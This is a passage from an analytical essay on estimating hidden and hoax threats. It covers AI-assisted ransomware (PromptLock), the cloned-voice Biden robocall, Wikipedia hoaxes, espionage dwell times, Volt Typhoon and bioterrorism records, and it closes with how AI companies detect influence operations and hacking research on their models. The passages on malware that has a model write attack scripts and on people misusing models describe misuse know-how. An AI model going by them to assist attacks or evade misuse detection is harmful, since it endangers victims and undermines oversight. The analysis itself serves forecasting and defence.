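A claim that an offender used AI adds another fact to verify, and sometimes there is no offender. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it described as the first known ransomware powered by AI. The program used an open-weight model to write its attack scripts while it ran. ESET had found it among files uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and said it looked like a trial version that nobody had used in a real attack.

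Researchers at New York University then recognised PromptLock as their own prototype, which they had built for a study and uploaded while testing it. ESET had described the program correctly and was careful in what it said about its use, but many readers probably remembered only "first AI-powered ransomware". A forecaster who entered PromptLock as an incident would have counted a research prototype as criminal activity.

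PromptLock's use of AI was unusually easy to confirm because the program contained the instructions it sent to the model. Investigators can also ask the company that runs a model whether it has records of the attacker's account, or they may find chatbot conversations on a seized computer. The style of the code or writing is much weaker evidence of AI use, since people copy from one another and AI models imitate people.

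These checks fail when an offender uses AI only to prepare. A program written with a chatbot's help may show no sign of it. If the offender ran an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has a record either. Unless the police seize that computer or the offender confesses, outsiders cannot tell whether the offender used AI.

There seems to be no reliable count of how often investigators misjudge whether attackers used AI, but the possible error can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose offenders used AI in 40 out of 100 attacks. In 5 of them the malicious program calls a model directly, and in 10 others an AI company finds the attacker's account. Investigators would then confirm AI use in only 15 of the 40. If they also wrongly labelled 5 of the other 60 attacks as AI-assisted because of how the code looked, they would record 20, still only half the true number.

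Reports of AI use can be biased in either direction. A victim may prefer to blame a sophisticated AI attack rather than an unchanged password, and security companies can sell protection against a new threat. Hughes and colleagues found that programmers on criminal forums may hide their use of AI because other members look down on it. Recorded Future judged that 2025 was not a breakout year for AI in cyberattacks and that most of the malicious software using AI was still at an early stage. That is useful evidence about programs that contained or called a model in 2025, but weaker evidence about attackers who used a chatbot to prepare. Unless one of the stronger checks shows whether AI was used, the safest database entry is "AI use unknown", because "no" would treat missing evidence as evidence that AI was not used.

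## Hoaxes, and why hoaxers confess or stay silent

Hacktivists who exaggerate an attack sign their claims because they want the credit. A hoaxer invents the whole event and needs people to notice it, but doesn't need to be known as its maker, and signing it would often expose the hoax. A successful hoax therefore draws wide attention, while its maker may never be identified.

### Why a hoaxer would own up

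Some hoaxers plan from the start to reveal the trick. For example, an artist who wants to show that a jury can't recognise a fake has to reveal the fake to make the point. Other hoaxers intend to stay hidden and confess only after someone exposes them, and some never confess.

The decision rule covers all of these cases if *A*, the value of the access an offender would lose by claiming an act, also includes the value of people continuing to believe the hoax. Someone who forges a photograph to ruin a politician loses much of the benefit by admitting it, so *A* is large. For the artist, *A* is close to zero, and the attention *a* comes only with the admission. Once a newspaper has debunked the forger's photograph and printed his name, few people still believe it and he has little anonymity to lose, and a confession lets him choose the motive that the public hears. A forecaster should therefore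 give little weight to a motive that a hoaxer first offers after being caught.

Until a hoax comes to light, a hoaxer who plans to reveal it and one who hopes to hide it forever both keep quiet. Dated evidence, such as an email written before anyone suspected a trick, can show which the hoaxer intended.

### Hoax articles on Wikipedia

The largest quantitative study of hoaxes, *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), examined 21,218 hoax articles from the English Wikipedia, where anyone can register and write an article. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a later dataset, contains 311. Each article in the larger study described something that did not exist, such as a language supposedly spoken on a Californian island. Volunteers checked, or "patrolled", each article soon after its creation, and then or later flagged it as a hoax and deleted it.

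Kumar and colleagues found that volunteers flagged 90 percent of the hoaxes within an hour of patrolling them, 92 percent within a day and 96 percent within a month. About 1 percent lasted more than a year. A hoax that lasted a day had a 50 percent chance of lasting at least another month and an 18 percent chance of lasting at least another year. Most had few readers, but 24 had more than 10,000 views.

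These figures cover only hoaxes that somebody eventually caught. Kumar and colleagues also trained a program to recognise hoaxes, and it found a Wikipedia article about a fictitious popcorn entrepreneur that had been online for almost seven years. The true share of long-lived hoaxes is therefore higher than one in a hundred, but how much higher is unknown.

The researchers studied the 301 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. To find out what set these hoaxes apart, they compared them with the same number of genuine articles and the same number of hoaxes that volunteers had caught during patrol.

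| | Genuine articles | Hoaxes that lasted | Hoaxes caught during patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 |
| Average share of plain text | 58% | 71% | 92% |
| Subject already mentioned in another article | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Author's account less than an hour old | 3% | 25% | 60% |

Plain text is what remains after removing links, images, references and formatting, so an article with a low share of it looks like a typical Wikipedia page. The hoaxes that lasted looked more genuine, and fewer of their authors had only just registered. Among new articles whose subject another article had already mentioned, the first mention was less than an hour old for 24 percent of the lasting hoaxes, compared with under 5 percent of genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that hoaxers planted many of these mentions without logging in, but they could not confirm it.

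Appearance matters because readers rely on it. In a separate experiment, people who saw a hoax beside a genuine article and could not look anything up identified the hoax 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The program identified it 86 percent of the time on the same pairs because it also used the author's editing history and the links between articles.

Wikipedia records accounts and edits but not why people write hoaxes, and Kumar and colleagues end by asking whether hoaxers enjoy vandalism or want some profit. Many of the accounts were new, which suggests that a lot of hoaxers were not building a reputation on the site, though they may have boasted to friends elsewhere. Occasionally a motive can be inferred from the article. A Glasgow call-centre worker wrote one that presented him as a highly decorated army officer. He seems to have wanted recognition, which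 he would have lost by confessing.

Timing offers another clue. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, studied 83 hoaxes and measured traffic to the pages that each one linked to, in the week before and the week after its creation:

relative change = (before − after) / (before + after)

They then subtracted the average result for genuine articles created on the same day. The difference was positive for 75 of the 83 hoaxes and averaged 0.123. If traffic around a typical genuine article were the same in both weeks, this would mean about 28 percent more traffic before a hoax than after. Hoaxers may choose subjects that people are already reading about because they want the fabrication noticed, but a popular subject might also give more people the idea of writing a hoax. The 83 hoaxes came from a list of hoaxes that had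 lasted more than a month or attracted press coverage, so they may not resemble the thousands that volunteers caught within an hour.

### Threats of chemical and biological attack

Hoaxes about poisons and germs matter more to a forecaster because a count of attempts can easily include threats. Tucker reports in the introduction to *Toxic Terror* that about 80 percent of alleged cases of chemical and biological terrorism were hoaxes. Before the late 1990s, the FBI typically saw about a dozen cases a year involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It opened 71 such investigations in 1997 and 146 in 1998.

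A forecaster who treated every investigation as an attempt would overestimate the number of real cases about fivefold. The FBI's totals are also compatible with either a doubling of real cases or no change. If 80 percent of the cases in each year were hoaxes, real ones rose from about 14 to about 29. But if there were 14 real cases in both years, the other 132 of the 146 cases in 1998 were hoaxes, a share of 90 percent.

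Hoaxes probably explain much of the rise. The FBI recorded one anthrax hoax in 1997 and more than 150 in 1998. The 1998 figure is higher than that year's total number of investigations, so the two totals, which Tucker took from separate news reports, must count different things. The 80 percent figure is also rough, because it comes from an April 1998 newspaper report that could not have covered hoaxes later that year.

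Tucker suggests that sensational news coverage, films and novels may have glamorised these weapons for potential offenders. If so, publicity about threats can produce more threats. Something similar may have happened after the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans. *Use of BW by Nonstate Actors* (Chamberlain, 2011) reports at least 7,000 false alarms and hoaxes worldwide by 6 November of that year ("BW" stands for biological weapons). That total includes honest mistakes by frightened people, who should not be counted as offenders.

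The share of incidents recorded as hoaxes can also depend on how an incident is defined. Chamberlain describes five databases covering 1900 to 1999 in which most entries were hoaxes. But a 1994 survey by Harvey McGeorge, which Tucker cites, counted more than 244 incidents since the First World War and classified 60 percent as actual use and only 30 percent as threats. McGeorge included the deliberate contamination of food, water and drugs, so his count covered ordinary criminal poisonings.

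Removing hoaxes from such a record corrects only one of its errors. Tucker points out that real incidents may have gone unnoticed if they caused no recognisable casualties. In the equation for recorded incidents, hoaxes add to the false claims, while failed attacks have a low probability of detection. The same record can therefore greatly overcount threats and undercount attempts.

### A prize photograph and a president's voice

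The Berlin artist Boris Eldagsen seems to have planned his reveal. In December 2022 he entered an AI-generated picture of two women, in the style of a 1940s family portrait, in the Sony World Photography Awards without mentioning AI. *Sony World Photography Awards 2023* (Eldagsen, 2023), a page on his website, gives his account of what followed. The organisers told him on 2 March 2023 that he had won, and he emailed them the next day about his use of AI. They replied that he could keep the award and announced it on 14 March without saying how he had made the picture. On 13 April he refused the prize at the ceremony in London.

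Eldagsen told Scientific American, in *How This AI Image Won a Major Photography Competition*, that he had entered three competitions to test whether they were prepared for AI images, and had disclosed the AI once they selected his. The organisers told the BBC that he had misled them about how much AI he had used, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Photographer refuses top award* (2023). But if Eldagsen quotes his emails accurately, he disclosed the AI before anyone caught him.

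He said he wanted photographers to debate whether AI images belong in their competitions. He also taught workshops on making such images, so the attention may have helped his business. He risked little because the rules allowed "any device", which also makes it debatable whether the entry was a hoax.

Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, also says that he planned a reveal. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, which regulates American telephone networks, he was responsible for 9,581 automated calls to voters on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary. An imitation of President Biden's voice asked them to save their vote for November, implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting then. The calls appeared to come from the number of a local Democrat who was campaigning for Biden.

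Kramer had written the script and arranged for Paul Carpenter, a magician, to make the recording for $150. The next morning he sent Carpenter a link to the news coverage and a message telling him to keep quiet. Kramer then stayed silent for weeks. On 23 February Carpenter told his story publicly and said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Three days later Kramer accepted responsibility.

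He said he wanted to wake the country up to the dangers of AI. He told Ramer (2024), in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, that he had planned to keep quiet until after the South Carolina primary, which fell between Carpenter's disclosure and his own. He estimated that he had spent about $500 and generated $5 million worth of media coverage.

The date Kramer gives is convenient but possible, and his silence fits either story, because a planned reveal also requires secrecy at first. The request to delete the emails fits badly with such a plan, since they were some of the best proof that he had staged the calls. But the evidence for that request is Carpenter's account, and Carpenter had reasons to shift the blame. Kramer had also done some work for a rival candidate, Dean Phillips, though he said he had acted alone. The FCC concluded that he had intended to deceive voters and had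 not wanted to get caught. Unlike Eldagsen, he has produced no dated evidence of a plan to come forward.

The courts did not settle Kramer's motive either. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). His defence relied partly on the argument that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary. That argument did not depend on his intent. In November 2025 a federal court ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters. He refused, as he had refused to pay the FCC's $6 million fine (Insurance Journal, 2025).

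Kramer's motive makes little difference to an estimate of harm, because he explained himself about five weeks after the vote, too late to help anyone who had believed the call.

### Images without a known maker

In October 2026, a video circulated of a large ship disappearing under an enormous wave. *Fact Check* (2026), from the fact-checking website Lead Stories, reports that two detection programs rated it as likely AI-generated, and that one identified a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance as the probable source. Copies had been online since at least March 2026, and nobody has identified the creator.

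The earlier copies carried a label saying that they were AI-generated, so the creator may not have meant to fool anyone. Whoever first posted the video without the label may be the hoaxer, or may have believed it was real. Something similar can happen to old pictures. People shared an image of a man flying from a roller coaster in Georgia, supposedly in October 2026, which Lead Stories traced to a 2025 reel of invented theme-park disasters. If a forecaster counts everyone who makes or posts a misleading image as a hoaxer, the count will include people who labelled their work honestly and people who were fooled.

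Technical traces often identify the tool but not the person who used it. In September 2026, Lead Stories found an invisible watermark in the earliest versions of a fake photograph of the German chancellor Friedrich Merz with Jeffrey Epstein. The watermark is good evidence that someone made the picture with Google's AI, but it does not show who.

### False emergency calls for sale

Swatting means making a false emergency call, for example about a shooting, so that armed police rush to a victim's address. The caller needs the police to believe the story and has good reason to hide from them, but a caller who charges for the service also has to be known to customers. Alan Filion, a teenager from California, advertised swatting online for a fee. According to American prosecutors, he made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, many of them about bombs or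 mass shootings. He pleaded guilty in November 2024 and was sentenced to four years in prison in February 2025.

Filion told buyers about his work and hid it from the police, much as sellers on criminal forums do. His attention-seeking is hard to separate from his advertising, because a frightening record also helped him sell his services.

A forecaster who counted each of his calls as a separate person planning violence would have recorded hundreds of would-be attackers instead of one teenager. The calls were still dangerous, since an armed response to an invented shooting can get someone killed. Where a customer chose the victim, the person with the grudge may never appear in the record.

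### Judging more dangerous users from hoaxes

A hoax is better evidence of the ability to do serious harm when both take the same skills, as they often do with synthetic media. Carpenter sent Kramer two versions of the imitation little more than an hour after receiving the script, using software that anyone could find online. A fraudster could imitate a company director in the same way, so the robocall was good evidence that people with modest skills and budgets could already do this in January 2024. It showed the minimum they could do then, and the tools have improved since.

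A letter threatening anthrax, by contrast, takes no scientific skill. The writer skips the steps Tucker considers difficult: obtaining a dangerous strain and spreading it so that people inhale it. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, failed in its biological attacks. A thousand threatening letters would therefore not be evidence that any of the writers could carry out the threat. If chatbots make such letters easier to write, the number of threats could rise sharply while the ability to carry them out stays the same.

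Forecasters who study mostly hoaxes that were caught quickly will also underestimate the skill of the most careful fabricators, who are the ones a fraud ring or a government would want to hire. On Wikipedia, the hoaxes that volunteers caught at once were cruder than the ones that lasted, and some hoaxes may never have been found.

Hoaxes are even weaker evidence about intentions. Hoaxers with a respectable reason, such as a warning or an artistic point, have more to gain from coming forward than those who wanted to swindle someone, so the known motives are probably more benign than the hidden ones. Someone who has a real biological agent usually has little reason to announce it before using it, unless he wants money or concessions, so most biological threats probably come from people who have no agent. But a police officer can't use that to decide whether a particular envelope is safe.

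A hoax also does not show that its maker will later attempt a real attack. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to follow identified hoaxers for years, and the hoaxers police identify are probably the less careful ones. Until researchers do this, a forecaster should record threats separately from attempts and count offenders as well as incidents. The count of threats still helps predict how often emergency services will have to respond to hoaxes.

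## How long hidden attacks stay hidden

Unlike hoaxers, who need an audience, spies usually do best when nobody notices them. Investigators' records of computer break-ins give some idea of how long intruders go unnoticed, and how much sooner victims learn about intruders who make demands. The comparison is harder in biology, because people may mistake a deliberate act for a natural outbreak.

### Who discovers an intrusion

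The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google-owned company, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into computer break-ins in 2025. It records who first alerted the victim.

| Who first revealed the intrusion | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware crews have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom, and their cases make up a large part of the 14 percent of investigations in which the attacker gave the first warning. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports that ransomware figured in 13 percent of the investigations. If attackers gave the first warning in 44 percent of those cases, ransomware accounts for about 6 of the 14 percentage points. The other 8 points come from the remaining 87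 percent of investigations, so outside ransomware the attacker gave the first warning in roughly one case in ten. Those attackers may not have wanted fame either. Extortion of some kind appeared in 23 percent of all investigations, so criminals who threatened to publish stolen data without locking any files could account for all 8 points.

Attackers who notify their victims don't necessarily tell anyone else. In the Dutch ransomware research, leak sites listed only about a tenth of attacks on medium-sized and large companies. The 14 percent therefore measures how often victims learn of an intrusion from the intruder, not how often intrusions become public.

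The kinds of intruder also differ in dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry into a network and the intrusion's discovery. The median in 2025 was 14 days overall, but 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Their employers give them access to the network without knowing who they are or whom they work for.

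Some attacks stay hidden for more than a year. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network, went unnoticed for 393 days on average. That average is a mean, which a few very long cases can pull upwards, so it isn't directly comparable to the median of 122 days.

Victims who found the intrusion themselves did so after a median of 9 days, compared with 25 days for those who heard about it from outsiders. Outsiders may be slower to notice intrusions, and they may also be the only ones who ever notice the best-hidden ones. If they are, a victim that gets no outside warning could take much longer than 25 days to find out.

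### Why the median moves

The median dwell time was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek, and had fallen to 10 days by 2023. It then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025. A change in the mix of cases can produce a fall like the one between 2015 and 2023, so the figures don't show that defenders became about fifteen times faster at finding spies.

Suppose a company investigates 40 spying cases that each went undetected for 120 days and 30 ransomware cases that each went undetected for 6. The median is 120 days. If the next year it investigates 40 spying cases and 60 ransomware cases with the same detection times, the median drops to 6 days, even though nobody detected spying any sooner.

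Mandiant attributes the recent rise largely to more cases of long-term espionage and more North Korean workers. Between 2024 and 2025, spying groups rose from 8 to 16 percent of the groups it observed, while groups seeking money fell from 55 to 41 percent. These are shares of groups, not of incidents, but they are consistent with that explanation. Because the overall median depends on the mix of offenders, it is of little use to a forecaster, who needs a separate median for each type.

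Even the separate figures are probably too low for the most patient intruders. Many organisations keep their computer logs for only 90 days. If an intruder entered 393 days before discovery, the logs from that day would have been gone for about 300 days. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that this leaves victims unable to tell how the intruder got in or how much he accessed. Investigators who can't find the beginning have to date the intrusion from the earliest surviving trace, which makes it look shorter than it was. Some intruders also deliberately destroy these traces.

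### Intrusions without a dwell time

Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody has discovered. Suppose spies break into 100 networks, and defenders find some of the intrusions after four months and never find the rest. The median dwell time is four months whether they find 50 or ten. The median therefore doesn't show how many intrusions remain hidden, which a forecaster needs to know to estimate the probability of detection.

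Better detection can make recorded dwell times longer. Bulgaria's new monitoring system added a five-year case, which raised the average. A rise in dwell time may therefore mean that spies are hiding better or that defenders have started to find old intrusions they used to miss. To tell which, one would need to know when each intrusion began and ended, and count how many of those begun in a given year have been found so far.

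The delay in discovering intrusions matters especially for judging how much spies use AI. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, since most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. It based that judgement on the cases its staff worked on in 2025, which exclude intrusions that began that year but were still undiscovered at the end of it. Intrusions by spies are more likely to be missed this way than those by extortionists.

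If the 122-day median still held, half of the spying intrusions that began on 5 August 2026 and that somebody eventually discovers would still be hidden on 5 December. Intrusions that nobody ever discovers would add to that number. A lack of known cases of spies using the newest models is therefore much weaker evidence that they haven't used them than the same lack would be for extortionists. Methods for correcting a count for late discovery belong with the threat model.

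### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the American government and its allies link to the Chinese state. Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries described it publicly on 24 May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The group's silence fits the decision rule, because this kind of access is worth keeping for years.

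The estimate of how long the group had been active grew after the first announcement. Bamber and Shelley date its activity from mid-2021, which would mean that the public did not notice it for about two years. In February 2024, however, American agencies reported signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*). Those intrusions must have begun by early 2019, more than four years before the first announcement. Five years is a minimum because investigators can find earlier traces but can rarely show that there were none.

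Exposure did not end the campaign. In early 2024, the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon used. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group then relied more heavily on a second network, in use since late 2023, whose hijacked devices it constantly replaces. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecommunications company Lumen, described this network on 28 October 2026. The team had by then warned hundreds of victims, including water, energy and transport organisations, defence contractors and government bodies. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing sources, that Energy Department facilities were also affected.

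The lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned that his team's findings were not "a complete census" of the group's activity, and said that much of the group's effort went into making its operations hard to discover and trace rather than into reaching its targets. An extortion crew has much less reason to work at hiding, since it plans to announce itself within days or weeks.

If Black Lotus Labs is right, the police operation of 2024 removed a network that investigators could see and left Volt Typhoon relying on one that was harder to see. In Manzi and Calderoni's simulation of drug trafficking, heavier enforcement also favoured the more secure organisations. A forecaster who measured Volt Typhoon's activity by the number of devices in its known network would have recorded a collapse in early 2024.

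Volt Typhoon is also a group that investigators know to look for, unlike spies no one has noticed. Lumen's *Introducing Showboat* describes a previously unreported malicious program that intruders had used against telecommunications companies since at least mid-2022. Defenders probably find a known group's new intrusions more easily than an unknown group's first ones, so the record will overstate the share of spying that known groups do.

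Governments can also hide behind other people's equipment. In April 2026, agencies in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and other countries warned that Chinese groups, including Volt Typhoon, were using networks of hijacked home and office devices to spy and steal data. The agencies called this method "deniable," according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). A victim who discovers such an intrusion first traces it to a stranger's device.

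### Whose intrusions security companies see

All of the dwell times above come from organisations that hired the same company. To be counted, an organisation had to learn of an intrusion, decide it needed outside help and be able to pay for it. The figures therefore leave out, for example, a small charity that never noticed an intrusion and a large bank whose own staff dealt with one. Organisations that can afford expert investigators may also have better alarms than most, which would make the typical dwell time look too short, but leaving out intrusions that victims quickly dealt with themselves would make it look too long.

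Security companies also choose which of their cases to write about. In a 2021 article, *A Tale of Two Cybers*, Lennart Maschmeyer, Ron Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared companies' public threat reports with those of independent research centres and found that the companies neglected attacks on civil society, including activists and other groups that can't pay for expensive protection. Companies have a commercial reason to write about sophisticated attackers and prominent victims, because such reports serve as advertising. Maschmeyer and colleagues concluded that researchers who rely on company reports get a distorted picture of conflict in cyberspace.

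This bias affects the comparison between offenders. A government that spies on a foreign defence contractor has a fair chance of appearing in a company's report. If it spies on exiled journalists, their computers may never be examined. A forecaster estimating how often states will use AI to monitor their critics would then have far fewer recorded cases to work with, and should not take the small number as evidence that such spying is rare.

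Capture-recapture, which Meurs and colleagues used to estimate unrecorded ransomware attacks, could in principle also estimate unrecorded espionage. It needs at least two independent lists of victims. An investigation firm's client list and a telecommunications company's list of the victims it has warned would be natural candidates, since the first company looks inside victims' networks and the second looks at traffic between networks. No such estimate for espionage seems to have been published.

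One obstacle is that the lists affect each other. Suppose an investigator has handled 60 spying cases, a telecommunications company has warned 80 victims, and 24 victims appear on both lists. The simple estimate of the total is

60 × 80 ÷ 24 = 200

But suppose that 12 of those 24 victims hired the investigator only because the telecommunications company had warned them. Without the warnings, the investigator would have had 48 cases, 12 of them on both lists, and the estimate would be

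48 × 80 ÷ 12 = 320

In this invented example, the overlap between the lists hides more than a third of the cases. Real lists have the same problem, because outsiders alerted the victim in 34 percent of Mandiant's cases. Security companies and governments also share information about spies, which makes their lists look more complete than they are.

The method also can't count intrusions that have no chance of appearing on any list. Extortionists tell nearly every victim, so nearly every ransomware attack has some chance of being reported to the police or a recovery company. If a spy goes unnoticed by the victim, the telecommunications company and the government, the intrusion won't be on any of their lists. The true number of spying intrusions is therefore probably higher than any such estimate, by an amount that researchers can't calculate from the lists. Victims' names are also usually confidential,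 so a researcher would need companies to share their client lists or let a trusted third party compare them.

### An outbreak that looked natural

In September 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, fell ill with food poisoning, and about 45 of them went to hospital. Nobody died. Investigators soon identified the pathogen and found that people had apparently caught it at the salad bars of several restaurants. The public therefore knew about the outbreak almost at once, but the crime behind it was hidden.

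Many local people blamed the Rajneeshees, a religious cult that had built a large commune nearby and was in conflict with its neighbours. State and federal epidemiologists considered the possibility of deliberate contamination but rejected it, partly because such crimes seemed so rare. The Centers for Disease Control reported that it knew of only one earlier case of intentional food contamination, in which a Canadian student had made four of his roommates ill. Researchers later found at least eight criminal cases between 1906 and 1970.

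Whether investigators recognize a deliberate outbreak can depend on how rare they assume such outbreaks are. Suppose, as an invented example, that they believe one outbreak in 1,000 is deliberate, and they then find evidence that is 20 times as likely in a deliberate outbreak as in a natural one. The chance that this outbreak is deliberate rises only to about 2 percent, so they could reasonably look for an ordinary explanation. If they had believed that one in 100 was deliberate, the same evidence would have raised the chance to about 17 percent, which is enough to call the police. An underestimate can also reinforce itself, because investigators who think deliberate outbreaks are rare will classify doubtful ones as natural, which makes deliberate ones look rare in the record.

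In September 1985, after several senior members had left the commune, the cult's leader publicly accused them of serious crimes and asked the authorities to investigate. Members then admitted the poisoning and said it had been a trial run for a further attack, meant to keep townspeople from voting in the November 1984 county election. Claiming responsibility would have ruined that plan, so the group had good reason to let people believe the outbreak was natural. Without the split in the cult, the 1984 outbreak might still be blamed on poor restaurant hygiene.

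The case took even longer to reach specialists. According to *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), the first official account appeared only in 1997. For thirteen years, anyone relying on official publications would have missed the only bioterrorist attack known to have made people ill in the twentieth century.

### Confirmed uses in a century of cases

Carus, a researcher at the National Defense University, tried to list every case in public sources in which somebody used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent during the twentieth century. His 2001 revision covers 269 alleged cases and treats 180 as confirmed, not counting those involving governments. Of the 180, 137 were threats or hoaxes. Offenders acquired and used an agent in only 21, five of them terrorist and 16 criminal.

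The count of threats that attracted publicity is probably nearly complete, because a threat only works if someone hears it. The count of 21 uses may be less complete. Carus writes that virtually all bioterrorists tried to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan depended on people not realising that the illness was deliberate. If only one use in ten had come to light, there would have been 210 uses, more than the number of threats. Nobody knows the real proportion, and Carus acknowledges that there may be other cases that nobody has publicly identified.

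Carus's main tables sort cases by type of offender, motive and decade, not by how they were discovered, but readers can roughly sort the five terrorist uses that way from his descriptions.

| Group | How its use of an agent became known |
|---|---|
| Rajneeshees (United States) | Members admitted it about a year later |
| Aum Shinrikyo (Japan) | It emerged after police investigated the group's 1995 nerve gas attack |
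| Dark Harvest (Britain) | The group left contaminated soil at a military research site as a protest |
| Mau Mau (Kenya) | The British authorities blamed people linked to the movement for poisoning livestock |
| Polish resistance | Several reports describe it, and a Polish official claimed 200 German deaths, which nobody has confirmed |

Only Dark Harvest clearly wanted the public to know at the time. It was making a political point about an island that the British military had contaminated during the Second World War, and apparently did not want to hurt anyone. In the Polish case, a resistance movement's side claimed credit for attacking a wartime enemy. The other three cases were revealed by other people or by the group's own members. Five cases are too few for a reliable percentage, but they suggest that the terrorists who meant to do harm were the least likely to disclose their attacks.

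The same pattern appears in the criminal cases. Murder was an aim in 17 of the 56 confirmed cases, and Carus found that would-be murderers were generally attracted by the hope that the death would look natural. Murders that succeeded in this way would be missing from the count. Extortionists, on the other hand, have to make a threat. Carus counts 16 extortion cases, and in only one is there evidence that the offender could have carried out the threat.

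Attacks on one person or a few people are also easier to overlook than an outbreak that fills a hospital. According to CDC's manual for epidemiologists, *Suspected Intentional Use Of Biologic And Toxic Agents*, they are more likely to encounter a crime against one or a few people than an act of terrorism or war. That is plausible for the cases epidemiologists see, but a single poisoning victim may see only a family doctor who has no reason to suspect anything.

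Carus's list also shows a steep rise over time, with 153 of its 180 confirmed cases dating from the 1990s. He concludes that criminals had become much more interested in biological agents. Part of the rise is certainly real, since most of these cases were a wave of anthrax hoaxes. But nobody had tried to compile a systematic public list of incidents before 1995, and older cases are harder to find. At first, only three of 12 terrorist cases appeared to come from the 1990s, but after Carus searched further, 19 of 27 did in his 2001 revision. Because further searching can change the trend that much, forecasters should be cautious about extending it into the future.

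### Secret weapons programmes

Governments can hide biological weapons for longer than any of these groups. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1975. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) recounts that the Soviet Union violated the treaty from then on and built the largest secret biological weapons programme the world had seen. Outsiders discovered this only between 1989 and 1992, 14 to 17 years later. Western governments learned much of what they know from two of the programme's senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992.

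A visible sign had appeared ten years before Pasechnik's defection, when a 1979 anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military site, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation believable. The Russian government acknowledged the military cause in 1992. As in Oregon, people were visibly ill, and the dispute was over the cause.

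Other hidden programmes were also discovered indirectly. Iraq kept a secret biological weapons programme from 1974, which United Nations inspectors confirmed in 1995. Aum Shinrikyo spent four years trying to produce and spread two biological agents, and outsiders learned of this only after it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. Al-Qaeda's biological weapons efforts in Afghanistan were discovered after American forces had occupied much of the country. Inspectors, police and soldiers made these discoveries after a war or a conspicuous attack, and no doctor noticed an unusual illness in any of the three cases. How long such a programme stays hidden therefore depends mostly on events that have little to do with how well it is concealed, which makes it hard to estimate the probability of detection from past cases.

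Because secret programmes leave so little evidence, observers can also overestimate how many there are. After the discovery of the Soviet programme, American officials repeatedly suggested that more and more countries were developing biological weapons. Their estimate peaked at about 13 countries in mid-2001 and then fell by between a quarter and a third, according to Leitenberg. Carus found 20 allegations of covert use or other activity by governments, but compelling evidence for only 11.

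A long period of secrecy is also poor evidence of skill. Like Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda never had a working biological weapon, and it had apparently not even begun laboratory work. Such failed attempts still matter a great deal for forecasting AI misuse. Carus found that several offenders wanted to kill large numbers of people but lacked the ability, and AI could help these people most. A group that tries in secret, fails and gives up will usually leave no record, so a forecaster who counts only known attempts will probably underestimate how many people might use that help.

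## What AI companies see of misuse on their own systems

A group that fails in secret may still leave a record if its members asked a commercial AI model for help. The company that runs the model can see what they typed and uploaded. If the model carried out tasks as an agent, the company can also see which commands it ran. Offenders often show this preparation to nobody else, so the company may learn of planned offences that have not yet happened or never will.

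An AI company can't see how people use its model's output once it leaves the service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains this limit for influence operations, in which people use fake accounts or news sites to sway public opinion. A social media company usually notices such an operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic may see someone use its model, Claude, to plan the campaign and write the posts, but it can't see who reads them. In one case, it removed an account that it traced to a French advertising agency. The account had helped fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest, but it had stopped the operation early, so this doesn't show how well the sites would have done otherwise.

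A company can also have a record of an operation without recognising it. Anthropic identified another influence operation, which placed pro-Russian material on a radio station in the Central African Republic, only after a tip from outside investigators.

Google can sometimes see both the preparation and the attack because it investigates break-ins as well as running a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026) describes a group linked to China that used Google's Gemini model to compile information on particular people, some of them in Pakistan. Google saw no attack resulting directly from this research, but the group soon included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign. A company that only ran a chatbot would have seen the research but could only have guessed its purpose.

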